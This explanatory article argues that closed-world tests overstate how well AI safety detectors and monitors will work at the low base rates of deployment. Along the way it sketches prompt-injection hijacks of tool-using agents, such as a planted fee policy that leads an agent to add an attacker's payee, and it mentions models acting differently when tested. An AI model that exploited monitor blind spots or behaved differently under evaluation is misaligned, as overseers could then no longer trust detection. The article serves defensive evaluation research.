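# Open-World and Closed-World Assumptions in AI Safety Detection

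## What a closed-world evaluation guarantees

AI developers use detectors to find things they want to stop, such as a user seeking help with a weapon, a model giving a deceptive answer, or an agent hijacked by a stranger's instructions. A detector scores each case and flags it if the score is high enough. Many detectors are language models that read another model's outputs, actions or reasoning, and these are called monitors. Before anyone relies on a detector, researchers test it on cases whose right answers they already know.

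A *closed-world evaluation* is a test that guarantees at least one of three things: targets are plentiful, their kinds are known in advance, or the true source is among the candidates. In *open-world deployment*, none of these is guaranteed, and the right answer is usually "nothing is there" or "none of these". A good test score can mean very little in deployment, even when the detector works just as well as it did in the test.

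Take a monitor that its developers test on 500 harmful and 500 benign transcripts, and then run on a million real sessions of which perhaps ten are harmful. Suppose the test came out like this (round numbers, for illustration):

| | Harmful | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 10 | 460 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 490 | 540 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The harmful transcripts are the *targets*, which the detector is meant to find. Every other transcript is a *benign case*. The monitor flags any transcript that scores at or above the *threshold*, so lowering the threshold moves both harmful and benign cases from the "Not flagged" row to the "Flagged" row.

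*Recall* is the share of targets that the monitor flags, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign cases flagged, 10 of 500, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are targets, 450 of 460, or about 98%. The *flag rate* is the share of all cases flagged, 46%, and *prevalence* (also called the base rate or the prior) is the share of all cases that are targets, 50%. Precision and the flag rate depend on prevalence because they combine both columns of the table, while recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one column.

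If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same across the million sessions, the monitor catches nine of the ten harmful ones and also flags 2% of the 999,990 benign ones, which is about 20,000. Its precision is then nine in roughly 20,009, or about one harmful session for every 2,200 flags. Bayes' rule is the same arithmetic done with rates instead of counts. Using the test's 98% precision to predict the share of flags that are correct, or the flag rate to estimate the share of sessions that are harmful, would give a figure more than 2,000 times too high.

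This calculation assumes that benign sessions in deployment look like the 500 benign transcripts someone chose for the test, which may not be true. The sample is also small. Even if the monitor had flagged none of the 500, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence. That would mean 6,000 false alarms in a million benign sessions, so a test of this size can't show whether a monitor is usable.

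### Where the words come from

"Closed world" began as a term in database logic. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguished two ways to interpret what a database leaves out. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that can't be proved from the database counts as false, while under the open-world assumption its truth is unknown. In Reiter's example of the closed-world assumption, an airline's database lists every flight and the cities it connects, so if no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, we can conclude that the flight doesn't connect them.

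A second example shows why such a rule is useful. There are four teachers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and three students, *A*, *B* and *C*. The database records that *a* teaches *A* and *B*, that *b* teaches *B*, and that *c* teaches *C*. If we ask who does not teach *B*, the obvious answer is *c* and *d*. Given only those four facts, ordinary logic returns no one, because the facts don't rule out that *c* also teaches *B*. To get the obvious answer under the open-world assumption, someone would have to enter eight further facts about who does not teach whom. The closed-world assumption supplies them by adding the negation of every basic statement that the database fails to prove, and the question is then answered from the enlarged set.

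The closed-world assumption requires the database to be complete. Reiter stated this presumption as "There are no gaps in our knowledge". The rule that whatever cannot be proved is false can also produce a contradiction. If the database records only that *a* or *b* has some property, it doesn't prove that either one in particular has it, so the rule denies both and contradicts the record.

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a later survey, illustrates the gap problem with a record on Marie Curie that lists only her Polish citizenship. Under the closed-world reading, she was not an Australian citizen, which is correct, while under the open-world reading the answer is unknown. But the record also omits her French citizenship, so the closed-world reading gives a definite wrong answer about that. The open-world reading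 avoids this error but can never give no as an answer. Which reading is better depends on whether the data is complete. A firm's records usually cover all its employees, but no database covers all the world's physicists.

Machine learning adopted the phrase "closed-world assumption" and changed its meaning. Witten and Frank's textbook *Data Mining* (2005) still uses it in a sense close to Reiter's, in a passage reproduced in course slides headed *Outside the Closed World*. One specifies only positive examples and assumes that everything else is negative, though the textbook adds that real problems rarely allow this. In image recognition, the meaning moved further from Reiter's. In *Beyond the closed-world assumption*, Denzler, Rodner and colleagues say a classifier makes the assumption when it assigns each test image to the most plausible of a fixed set of classes it was trained on.

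The two uses give nearly opposite behaviour when nothing fits. Reiter's database returns "no" because it treats every missing fact as false. A classifier with a fixed list cannot reject an input, since it assumes that every input belongs to a listed class, so it returns the least bad match. This is much closer to what Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, called the "domain closure assumption" and distinguished from the closed-world assumption. Under domain closure, the individuals in the database are all the individuals there are, as when a detective assumes that the culprit must be one of the guests.

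"Open world" also took on an additional meaning. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) distinguished open-world recognition from open-set recognition, in which unknown classes may appear after training. Open-world recognition also requires the system to label inputs from those classes as unknown, pass them to people who name the new classes, and then learn those classes without retraining from scratch. Open-world deployment as defined above does not involve this learning, so a misuse detector can operate in an open world for years without learning a new category.

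In computer security, the standard case is website fingerprinting, where an eavesdropper uses the pattern of someone's encrypted traffic to guess which web page they are visiting. *WFDefProxy* (2021) gives the usual definitions, in which the victim visits only pages on the eavesdropper's list in the closed-world scenario and visits other pages as well in the open-world scenario. *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (2017) counts *n* possible answers for a list of *n* sites in a closed world and *n* + 1 in an open world. The extra answer is "none of them", which covers every other site on the internet. Adding more unlisted sites to the open-world setting made the outcome less uncertain, because "none of them" became more likely to be correct.

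So a fingerprinting test becomes "open" when it allows that extra answer, even if the answer is rarely the right one. *Robust Website Fingerprinting Through the Cache Occupancy Channel* (2018) started with 10,000 recordings of visits to 100 listed sites and added 5,000 recordings of visits to unlisted ones, so two thirds of the test recordings were of targets. *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) tested on 9,500 listed and 20,000 unlisted visits, so just under a third were targets, and it warns about the base-rate fallacy. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) reported precision at a stated ratio, mainly ten unlisted visits to each listed one, which puts prevalence at about 9%. Stating the ratio is an improvement because readers who expect a different one can recalculate the precision, but 9% is still far higher than ten in a million.

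### Three guarantees, given separately

A test of an AI safety detector can be open or closed in three separate respects, so it can be open in one and closed in another.

Tests of detectors for hijacked agents routinely guarantee plenty of targets. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in what a tool returns. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of these detectors. Most of the detectors work from the record of tool calls. In test sets with both normal and abnormal cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed some work, but the same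 result in all eleven is unlikely to be chance. Successful hijacks are presumably a small part of real traffic, though how small is a guess. Abbasi and colleagues ran their own tests at 1% to 10%, and the lower end was set by the size of their test pool rather than by any field measurement.

Knowing in advance which kinds of behavior to look for is a separate advantage, which Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured in *Unknown Unknowns*. They defined ten categories of "hidden intention", covert agendas in a model's answers such as commercial promotion or false claims of authority, and made models produce answers with and without them. Ten language models then judged the answers, first with a description of the category to look for and then with only a general instruction to look for manipulation. All ten were less accurate without the description. OpenAI's o3 missed 22% of the manipulative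 answers with the description and 52% without it, while the newer GPT-5.4 missed 18% and 27%. Claude Opus 4 instead raised more false alarms, flagging 15% of the clean answers with the description and 66% without it. Some of these extra false alarms may be correct, since an answer can contain a second kind of manipulation that the label ignores, but this doesn't explain the extra misses. Giving the judge all ten definitions at once recovered only part of the lost accuracy, so knowing which category to look for helps more than knowing the full list.

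In attribution, the task of identifying where something came from, a closed-world evaluation guarantees that the true source is on the list of candidates. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, built a benchmark for identifying which of five families of language models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama) wrote a text. Their method scores the text under a model of each family's writing and returns the family with the highest score, so it would attribute a text from a sixth family to one of these five. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, observe that most earlier work on attribution also picks from a predefined list. Their own main experiment picks from eight families, which sets the chance level at 12.5%.

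Attribution of blame works similarly. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected logs from 127 multi-agent systems, kept only failed runs, and had experts mark the agent most responsible for each failure. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time. "No agent was at fault" is never the right answer in this dataset, although the annotators had to check whether a failure occurred because a website lacked the information. If the same method were run on all of a system's logs, it would select an agent to blame in every one, even though most logs are presumably unremarkable.

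Set side by side, the tests show how freely the guarantees come apart:

| Test | Targets plentiful | Kinds known | Source among candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastav and colleagues, judge told the category | yes | yes | not asked |
| Srivastav and colleagues, judge not told | yes | no | not asked |
| Abbasi and colleagues, one benchmark with attacks reweighted to 2% | no | yes | not asked |
| Ko and colleagues, new subjects and model versions | yes | families yes, versions no | yes |
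| *Robust Website Fingerprinting Through the Cache Occupancy Channel*, open-world test | yes | yes | no |

Readers are most likely to misread the second row. Srivastav and colleagues describe the setting without categories as open-world, which is accurate with respect to the kinds of manipulation. But half the answers in their testbed are still manipulative, so they had to calculate separately how precision would fall at lower prevalence.

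### Distribution shift and evaluation awareness

A closed-world evaluation can still test thoroughly for distribution shift, where the data a detector is used on differ from the data it learned from. Ko and colleagues ran such a test. Their method was right 99.72% of the time on familiar subjects and model versions and 74.27% of the time when both were new, but every text still came from one of the five families.

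Prevalence can also change while the sessions within each class stay the same. In the million-session example, the harmful and benign sessions look just like their counterparts in the test, and only the proportions differ. As Abbasi and colleagues point out, a change in prevalence leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged, so recall and the false-positive rate carry over from the test but precision does not. Statisticians count a change in prevalence as a kind of distribution shift, but the usual remedy for shift, more varied training data, helps here only to the extent that it lowers the false-positive rate.

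Unlisted kinds of target are closer to ordinary distribution shift, because a new kind can score differently from the old ones. A missing source is worse than shift, because a method that must always name a listed model gets every text from an unlisted model wrong. If 40% of texts come from unlisted models, the method cannot be right more than 60% of the time, however it is trained.

Evaluation awareness is a separate problem, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, changing what there is to detect. The three guarantees concern the test set, and they hold or fail whether or not the model notices the test. Abbasi and colleagues scored recordings of finished sessions, so the agents could hardly have reacted to the detector, yet the share of attacks still mattered.

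Evaluation awareness and the effect of prevalence also require different evidence. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) lists evaluation awareness among the properties that only a comparison of two runs can reveal, since either run may look blameless by itself. In Xu's experiments, language-model monitors that applied a rule to an imagined second run scored 50.4%, no better than chance, while the same rule applied to an actual second run scored 90.0%. Seeing the effect of prevalence requires only the table of counts and a rough estimate of how many of the million sessions are harmful, though the estimate is much harder to get.

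## How precision falls as the target becomes rarer

Suppose that a share π of all cases are targets, and that a detector has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. Out of *N* cases it correctly flags π*rN* targets and wrongly flags (1 − π)*fN* benign cases. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and *N* cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Bayes' rule relates a detector's recall to its precision. Recall is the probability that a target is flagged, and precision is the probability that a flagged item is a target. Converting one into the other requires the prevalence of targets.

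The rule is easier to use with odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

The detector affects precision only through the ratio *r*/*f*, called the likelihood ratio. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds by 90. Odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99, slightly worse than even.

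The denominator of the first formula is the flag rate, so precision equals prevalence times recall divided by the flag rate. An operator can measure the flag rate without checking which flags are correct. Because recall can't exceed 100%, precision can't exceed prevalence divided by the flag rate. If a monitor flags 1% of sessions and at most one session in 10,000 is harmful, then at most 1% of its flags are correct.

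### One detector at five prevalences

The table shows the same detector, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, at prevalences from one in two down to the earlier example's ten in a million. The last two columns show the false-positive rate at which precision would be 50%, and the number of benign test cases needed to establish that rate.

| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per correct flag | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision | Benign test cases needed, with none flagged |
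|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.01 | 90% | a few |
| 1% | 47.6% | 1.1 | 0.91% | 330 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 11 | 0.090% | 3,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 111 | 0.0090% | 33,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.09% | 1,111 | 0.00090% | 330,000 |

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) work through the middle rows as counts in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*. Their hypothetical defence against impersonation on calls stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions through. In 100,000 interactions of which 0.1% are attacks, it stops 90 attacks and interrupts 999 legitimate interactions, so its precision is 8.3%. Precision would rise to 47.4% if the defence interrupted only 0.1% of legitimate interactions, but only to 9.1% if it stopped every attack and still interrupted 999 legitimate interactions.

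The fourth column comes from setting the odds of a correct flag to one, which gives *f* = *r*π/(1 − π). When targets are rare, this is close to *r*π, so the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the prevalence for even half the flags to be correct.

The last column uses the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound on a detector's false-positive rate at about 3/*n* when it flags none of *n* independent benign cases. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in those cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*nf*), which falls to 5% when *nf* is about 3. A clean result on 500 benign transcripts therefore gives a bound of 0.6%, which supports a claim of 50% precision only where at least 0.7% of cases are targets.

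These sample sizes are minimums, and a detector that only just meets the requirement will probably fail the test. On a test of 3/*f* cases, it would raise three false alarms on average and would have only a 5% chance of raising none. For an 80% chance of raising none, its true false-positive rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the rate the test is meant to establish. A single false alarm raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The rule also assumes independent cases, so a thousand benign transcripts generated from ten templates may be equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent ones.

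### The argument in computer security

In computer security, this argument goes back to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and an expanded version the next year, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. An intrusion detection system reads a network's activity logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000.

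With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce that share only to about 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises intrusions. Several of the systems with published test results had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, although the best came close to the rate needed. The site was imaginary, and Axelsson called its probabilities subjective and asked for measurements to replace them.

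Axelsson also raised a question about units. The calculation treats ten log records as one event, and a different unit would give different rates. Similarly, a language-model monitor might score messages, sessions or users. Suppose it scores single messages with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a session has 100 messages. If the errors are independent, about 9.5% of benign sessions will contain at least one false alarm. Using the per-message false-positive rate with a per-session prevalence in the formula would therefore make precision look far too high.

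### When only the mix of cases changes

All these figures hold only if recall and the false-positive rate are the same as in the test, as they are when only prevalence changes. Recall will be lower if the remaining targets are harder to detect than those in the test. The benign cases also often differ from those in the test, which can change the false-positive rate substantially.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) checks the formula on one detector applied to three pools of cases, labelled with the abbreviations of US economic announcements. Targets made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the pools, and precision was 100%, 91% and 18.3%. Averaging the first two results gives 95.5%, more than five times the precision in the third pool. Bayes' rule gives 17.7% for the third pool, but that calculation uses the pool's own prevalence and recall, which someone about to deploy a detector would not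 know for certain. Only the false-positive rate, 36.1%, was common to all three pools. The 100% result provides no information about the detector, because every flag is correct in a pool that contains only targets.

### Why AUROC does not show the fall

Many evaluations summarise a detector with a single number, the AUROC, which is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the chance that a random target scores higher than a random benign case. Neither rate depends on prevalence, so the curve and its area are the same whether targets are half of all cases or one in a million. The detector in the table above would have the same AUROC in all five rows. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) likewise notes that AUROC favours neither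 class, because it is built from rates, but doesn't reflect the absolute number of errors.

AUROC also gives equal weight to every part of the false-positive axis, though when targets are rare, nearly all of that axis covers false-positive rates too high to be useful. In an invented example, detector A scores every target above 99.9% of benign cases but below the other 0.1%, so its AUROC is 0.999. Detector B scores 90% of targets above every benign case and scatters the other 10% at random among the benign cases, so its AUROC is 0.95. At a prevalence of 0.01%, A's precision is at most about 9% at any threshold, because the benign cases that outscore every target are ten times as numerous as the targets. B can find 90% of the targets with no false alarms, but choosing by AUROC would favor A.

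For the same reason, Axelsson cut off the false-positive axis of such curves at 5% in one diagram and 0.01% in the other. On a full axis, the region that mattered would have been too small to see.

### Measures that respond to rarity

The simplest remedy is to report recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Dividing recall by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which readers can use to calculate precision at whatever prevalence they expect. The number of benign test cases limits how low the fixed rate can be. For example, 500 cases are too few for a rate of 0.1%, which would correspond to half a false positive.

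A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead when targets are scarce because readers misinterpret specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. In the table above, precision falls from 98.9% to 0.09% as targets become rarer, even though specificity stays at an excellent-sounding 99%. But a precision-recall curve shows precision at the test set's prevalence, so if half the test cases are targets, the curve will look as reassuring as AUROC.

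The same dependence makes precision hard to compare over time. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, show a fraud detector whose precision-recall area fell over a period in which fraud also became rarer, so the area alone couldn't reveal whether the detector had got worse. Their solution is to recalculate precision for a chosen reference prevalence π₀. If the detector flagged *TP* targets and *FP* benign cases in a test with prevalence π, then

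$$\text{adjusted precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + w \times FP}, \qquad w = \frac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}$$

The weight *w* scales up the number of false alarms to what it would be if targets were as rare as π₀. In the first example, the monitor flagged 450 harmful and 10 benign transcripts in a balanced test. For a reference prevalence of 1%, *w* is 99, and precision falls from 98% to 450/(450 + 990), or 31%. For ten in a million, *w* is 99,999, and about one flag in 2,200 is correct, as before.

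The adjustment also multiplies the sampling error. Ten false alarms among 500 benign cases are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 3.6%, so the precision estimated at 31% could be anywhere from about 20% to 49%, before allowing for error in recall.

The same answer can also be reached by discarding targets at random until the test set has the desired prevalence. Siblini and colleagues did this with credit-card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, and the average over 1,000 random draws was very close to the result of their formula. The formula takes less computation and uses all the data. Abbasi and colleagues use it to adjust *average precision*, which summarises precision across all thresholds in one number, and compare detectors of hijacked agents on the adjusted score. Because the formula keeps every attack in the pool at every prevalence, they could calculate their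 margins of error from the full pool.

The choice of measure matters more when targets are rare. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of 614 datasets, most of them roughly balanced, and found that even the two measures that agreed least had an average rank correlation of 0.81. On the four datasets where targets were under 1% of cases, many measures often disagreed about which model was best. Four datasets are a small sample, but the disagreement makes sense because the measures give false alarms very different weights. Precision-recall area adjusted to a 50% prevalence agreed better with AUROC than with ordinary precision-recall area. Adjusting to the wrong prevalence can therefore lead to choosing the wrong detector, and Siblini and colleagues advise using the lowest prevalence expected in deployment.

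### The dispute over precision-recall area

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue against the common claim that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is simply a better measure than AUROC when targets are rare. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and 135 cite only works that don't make the claim.

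Their argument starts from a pair of formulas. Set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen target, and let *f* be the false-positive rate and *q* the flag rate at that threshold. Averaging over targets,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[f], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f}{q}\right]$$

Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, the only difference is the division by the flag rate, *q*. Few cases score above a high threshold, so *q* is small there, and AUPRC therefore penalises false alarms near the top of the ranking most heavily.

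A list of ten cases ranked by score shows how large the difference can be. Targets are in second and tenth place, and the other eight cases are benign. Swapping the first two cases moves a target to first place, and swapping the last two moves the other target from tenth to ninth. Either swap raises AUROC by 0.0625, because each corrects one of the 16 target-benign pairs. Average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, rises by 0.25 for the first swap and by 0.011 for the second.

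The model's use determines whether the top of the list deserves this extra weight. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC where false alarms are a serious problem, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising molecules. They recommend AUROC where missed targets are a serious problem, as in early cancer screening, because the threshold will be low and the order of cases at the top won't affect who gets missed. They also prefer AUROC when nobody yet knows how the model will be used.

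They also found that AUPRC tends to favour groups in which targets are more common. In a simulation with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, they repeatedly generated 15 random reshufflings of the scores and kept the one with the best AUPRC, and the AUROC of the 1% group fell. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the bias grew with the gap between them. If this carries over to misuse detection, where some kinds of request are presumably much rarer than others, choosing a monitor by AUPRC could improve detection of the common kinds and neglect the rare ones, which would be harmful if the rare ones are the most dangerous.

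*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also defends AUROC, finding "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". AUPRC is usually lower than AUROC for rare events, but the two measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that AUROC exaggerates performance. Siblini and colleagues disagree, arguing that AUROC gives false alarms too little weight because it divides them by the huge number of benign cases instead of comparing them with the targets found.

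McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone doesn't determine whether to compare models by AUROC or AUPRC. But that dispute is about ranking models, and someone deciding whether to switch on a monitor needs to know what share of its flags will be correct. Neither AUROC nor an AUPRC from a balanced test shows this. A safety monitor also fits neither recommendation well, since a missed target may do serious harm, yet the threshold has to stay high because people can review only a limited number of flags. Recall and the false-positive rate at the thresholds under consideration, reported with the number of benign cases tested, are more useful than either area.

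### Detectors compared at a stated prevalence

A modest difference in precision on a balanced test can become decisive when the target is rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared a single detector with an ensemble that combines five scores, including that detector's own, on 1,000 real and 1,000 AI-generated photographs of faces. Both classified 94.7% of the images correctly. The ensemble caught more of the fakes, 96.0% against 90.1%, and scored slightly higher on F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall. But its precision was lower, at 93.6% against 99.2%.

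The single detector wrongly flagged 7 of the real photographs, and the ensemble flagged 66. If 1% of images were fake, the single detector's precision would be 56.5% and the ensemble's 12.8%. If 0.1% were fake, their precision would fall to 11.4% and 1.4%. The single detector has the higher precision at every prevalence, including 50%, but which detector one would want to use still changes with prevalence. The detectors also differ in accuracy. At 1% prevalence, the ensemble would be right on 93.4% of images, while a program that called every image real would be right on 99%.

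AUROC ranked the two correctly here, at 0.9961 and 0.9896, but a gap of less than 0.01 gives little indication of a fourfold difference in precision. The exact figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts. With only seven false alarms, the 56.5% could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 76%. Singh and colleagues also found that the real and fake photographs they sampled had different compression settings, so a program could tell them apart using only the file header. On a second set of 80 screenshots, they couldn't distinguish any detector's performance from chance.

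*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, reports precision at assumed prevalences of 1% to 5%. At 2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 references it flags are false alarms, and a flag only doubles the odds that a reference is bad. The benchmark also confirms that the tools rank in the same order by precision at every prevalence, as they must when each tool's recall and false-positive rate are fixed. The assumed prevalences may well be too high. One of the few available counts found problems in 53 of 4,841 papers at a 2025 machine-learning conference, or about 1%. Since a paper has many references, the share of bad references is presumably much lower.

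*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the same calculation to monitors of AI agents. It pairs ethical and unethical sequences of actions for the same task, and the monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical sequences and has at least 70% precision at a prevalence of 8%. None of the seven monitors in the main comparison qualified. The final column below gives their estimated precision at a prevalence of 0.1%.

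| Monitor | Share of unethical sequences missed | Precision at 8% | Precision at 0.1% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% | unknown |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89.2% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.3% | 87.8% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 44.5% | 82.8% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 31.8% | 44.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% | 0.6% |

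The 8% figure estimates the share of user queries that are malicious, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges in a footnote that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave. If agents covertly pursue unethical aims in far fewer than 8% of tasks, which seems likely, most flags from six of these monitors would be wrong. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms, which, taken at face value, means its precision is 100% at any prevalence. But even zero false alarms on 1,000 ethical sequences would be consistent with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and at a prevalence of 0.1% that would mean a precision of about 19%.

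## How the choice of benign examples changes the false-alarm rate

A detector's false-positive rate depends on which benign cases it is run on, although the precision formula treats the rate as fixed. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text meant to override a language model's instructions. One detector, a simple list of keywords and patterns, flagged none of 1,848 ordinary benign prompts but 337 of 1,472 (23%) benign prompts on security and related topics.

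The rate can vary this way even when nobody picks difficult examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to recognise malicious prompts. It then tested the probe on five collections of everyday benign text, excluding each collection from the training data when testing on it. The probe flagged 0.4% of instructions written for training chatbots and 17.4% of emails from the energy company Enron. A paper that used only one of these collections could have reported either figure as the probe's false-positive rate.

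If benign traffic contains several kinds of case, and kind *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of it and has false-positive rate *f*ₖ, the overall rate is a weighted sum:

$$f = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_K f_K, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K = 1$$

Adjusting a test result for prevalence changes the balance between targets and benign cases but leaves these weights as the test's designers chose them.

The best detector that Shire and Kim trained catches about 99% of injections. It flags 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts and 31.4% of benign prompts on security-related topics, which they drew from public collections. The table shows the effect of making these benign security-related prompts more common while keeping injections at one prompt in 1,000.

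| Security-related share of benign prompts | Overall false-positive rate | Share of false alarms they cause | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 7.4% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 20% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 74% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 16.3% | 96% | 0.6% |

Security-related prompts cause half the false alarms once they reach about 4% of benign traffic. A general chatbot and a help desk for programmers could therefore have very different precision with the same detector and the same share of attacks.

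### Hard negatives

A *hard negative* is a benign case that closely resembles a target. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, includes 1,500 of them. In one, an email asks for a document to be sent to an audit address, and the agent's own message mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. But the audit address belongs to the user's company, and the agent does only what the user asked. In a hijacked session, a bank's fee lookup returns a fake policy that demands customer data, and the agent adds the attacker's address as a payee. The two sessions use similar wording, so a detector has to compare the agent's actions with the user's request and contacts.

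The language model that generated the sessions also reviewed them, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives on the grounds that they contained suspicious content and should be labeled malicious. It also rejected 96% of the sessions in which the hijack ran to the end, often as unconvincing, so the rejection rate for hard negatives isn't a clean measure of a false-positive rate. Pinjari and Saint-Germain audited 1,200 sessions by hand and found 99.6% of the labels correct.

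AgentDrift also contains 1,500 failed attacks, in which the agent reads the planted instruction and refuses it. An operator looking for hijacked sessions would count these as benign, while one looking for attempts would count them as targets. The choice matters because failures can greatly outnumber successes. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that in a public challenge to attack an email assistant, 0.8% of submissions fully succeeded in the first phase and 0.3% in the second.

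Hard negatives also vary in difficulty. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several safety classifiers on NotInject, a set of benign prompts that contain words typical of injections. The classifier Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. These were only 2 and 12 prompts, but two other classifiers also flagged more as the number of words rose.

One obvious remedy is to train on hard negatives, but Shire and Kim found that its success depends on where the test examples come from. They wrote 600 of their difficult prompts to fixed guidelines and took the other 872 from public collections. After they added 419 written hard negatives to the training data, their best detector's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the collected ones. Testing only on written prompts would have made the problem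 look solved. Larger sets of written examples worked no better than smaller ones, and Shire and Kim did not try training on collected prompts.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the false-alarm problem either. In one training run, the detector gave 32% of the difficult benign prompts an attack score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Even at the best threshold that kept F1 on the ordinary test at 0.95 or above, the detector flagged an average of 22.6% of the collected prompts.

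### Testing detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations. Besides the high share of attacks in the test sets, they found that six evaluations had no test on a second benchmark or source, and only one tested the detector against attackers who adapt to it. They then ran the missing tests, except for adaptive attacks, on two benchmarks.

From AgentDrift they took 831 hijacked and 825 benign test sessions, 225 of which were hard negatives. The other benchmark was AgentDojo, in which real language models carry out office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in what the tools return. Its recorded runs supplied 2,294 hijacked and 392 benign sessions. The researchers trained five detectors:

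- The behaviour model is a logistic regression on ten features that don't name any tool, such as the number of calls and the average length of the tools' outputs.
- The combined model adds a count of how often the agent called each tool.
- The sequence model is a small recurrent network that reads the tools in order, along with the ten features.
- The embedding model turns the full text of each step into a vector that represents its meaning, and reads the vectors in order.
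- The text model is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the session.

For each one, they set the threshold that flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data and never adjusted it on test data. A company with no labelled attacks from its own agents would have to set its threshold in much the same way, using attacks from other sources.

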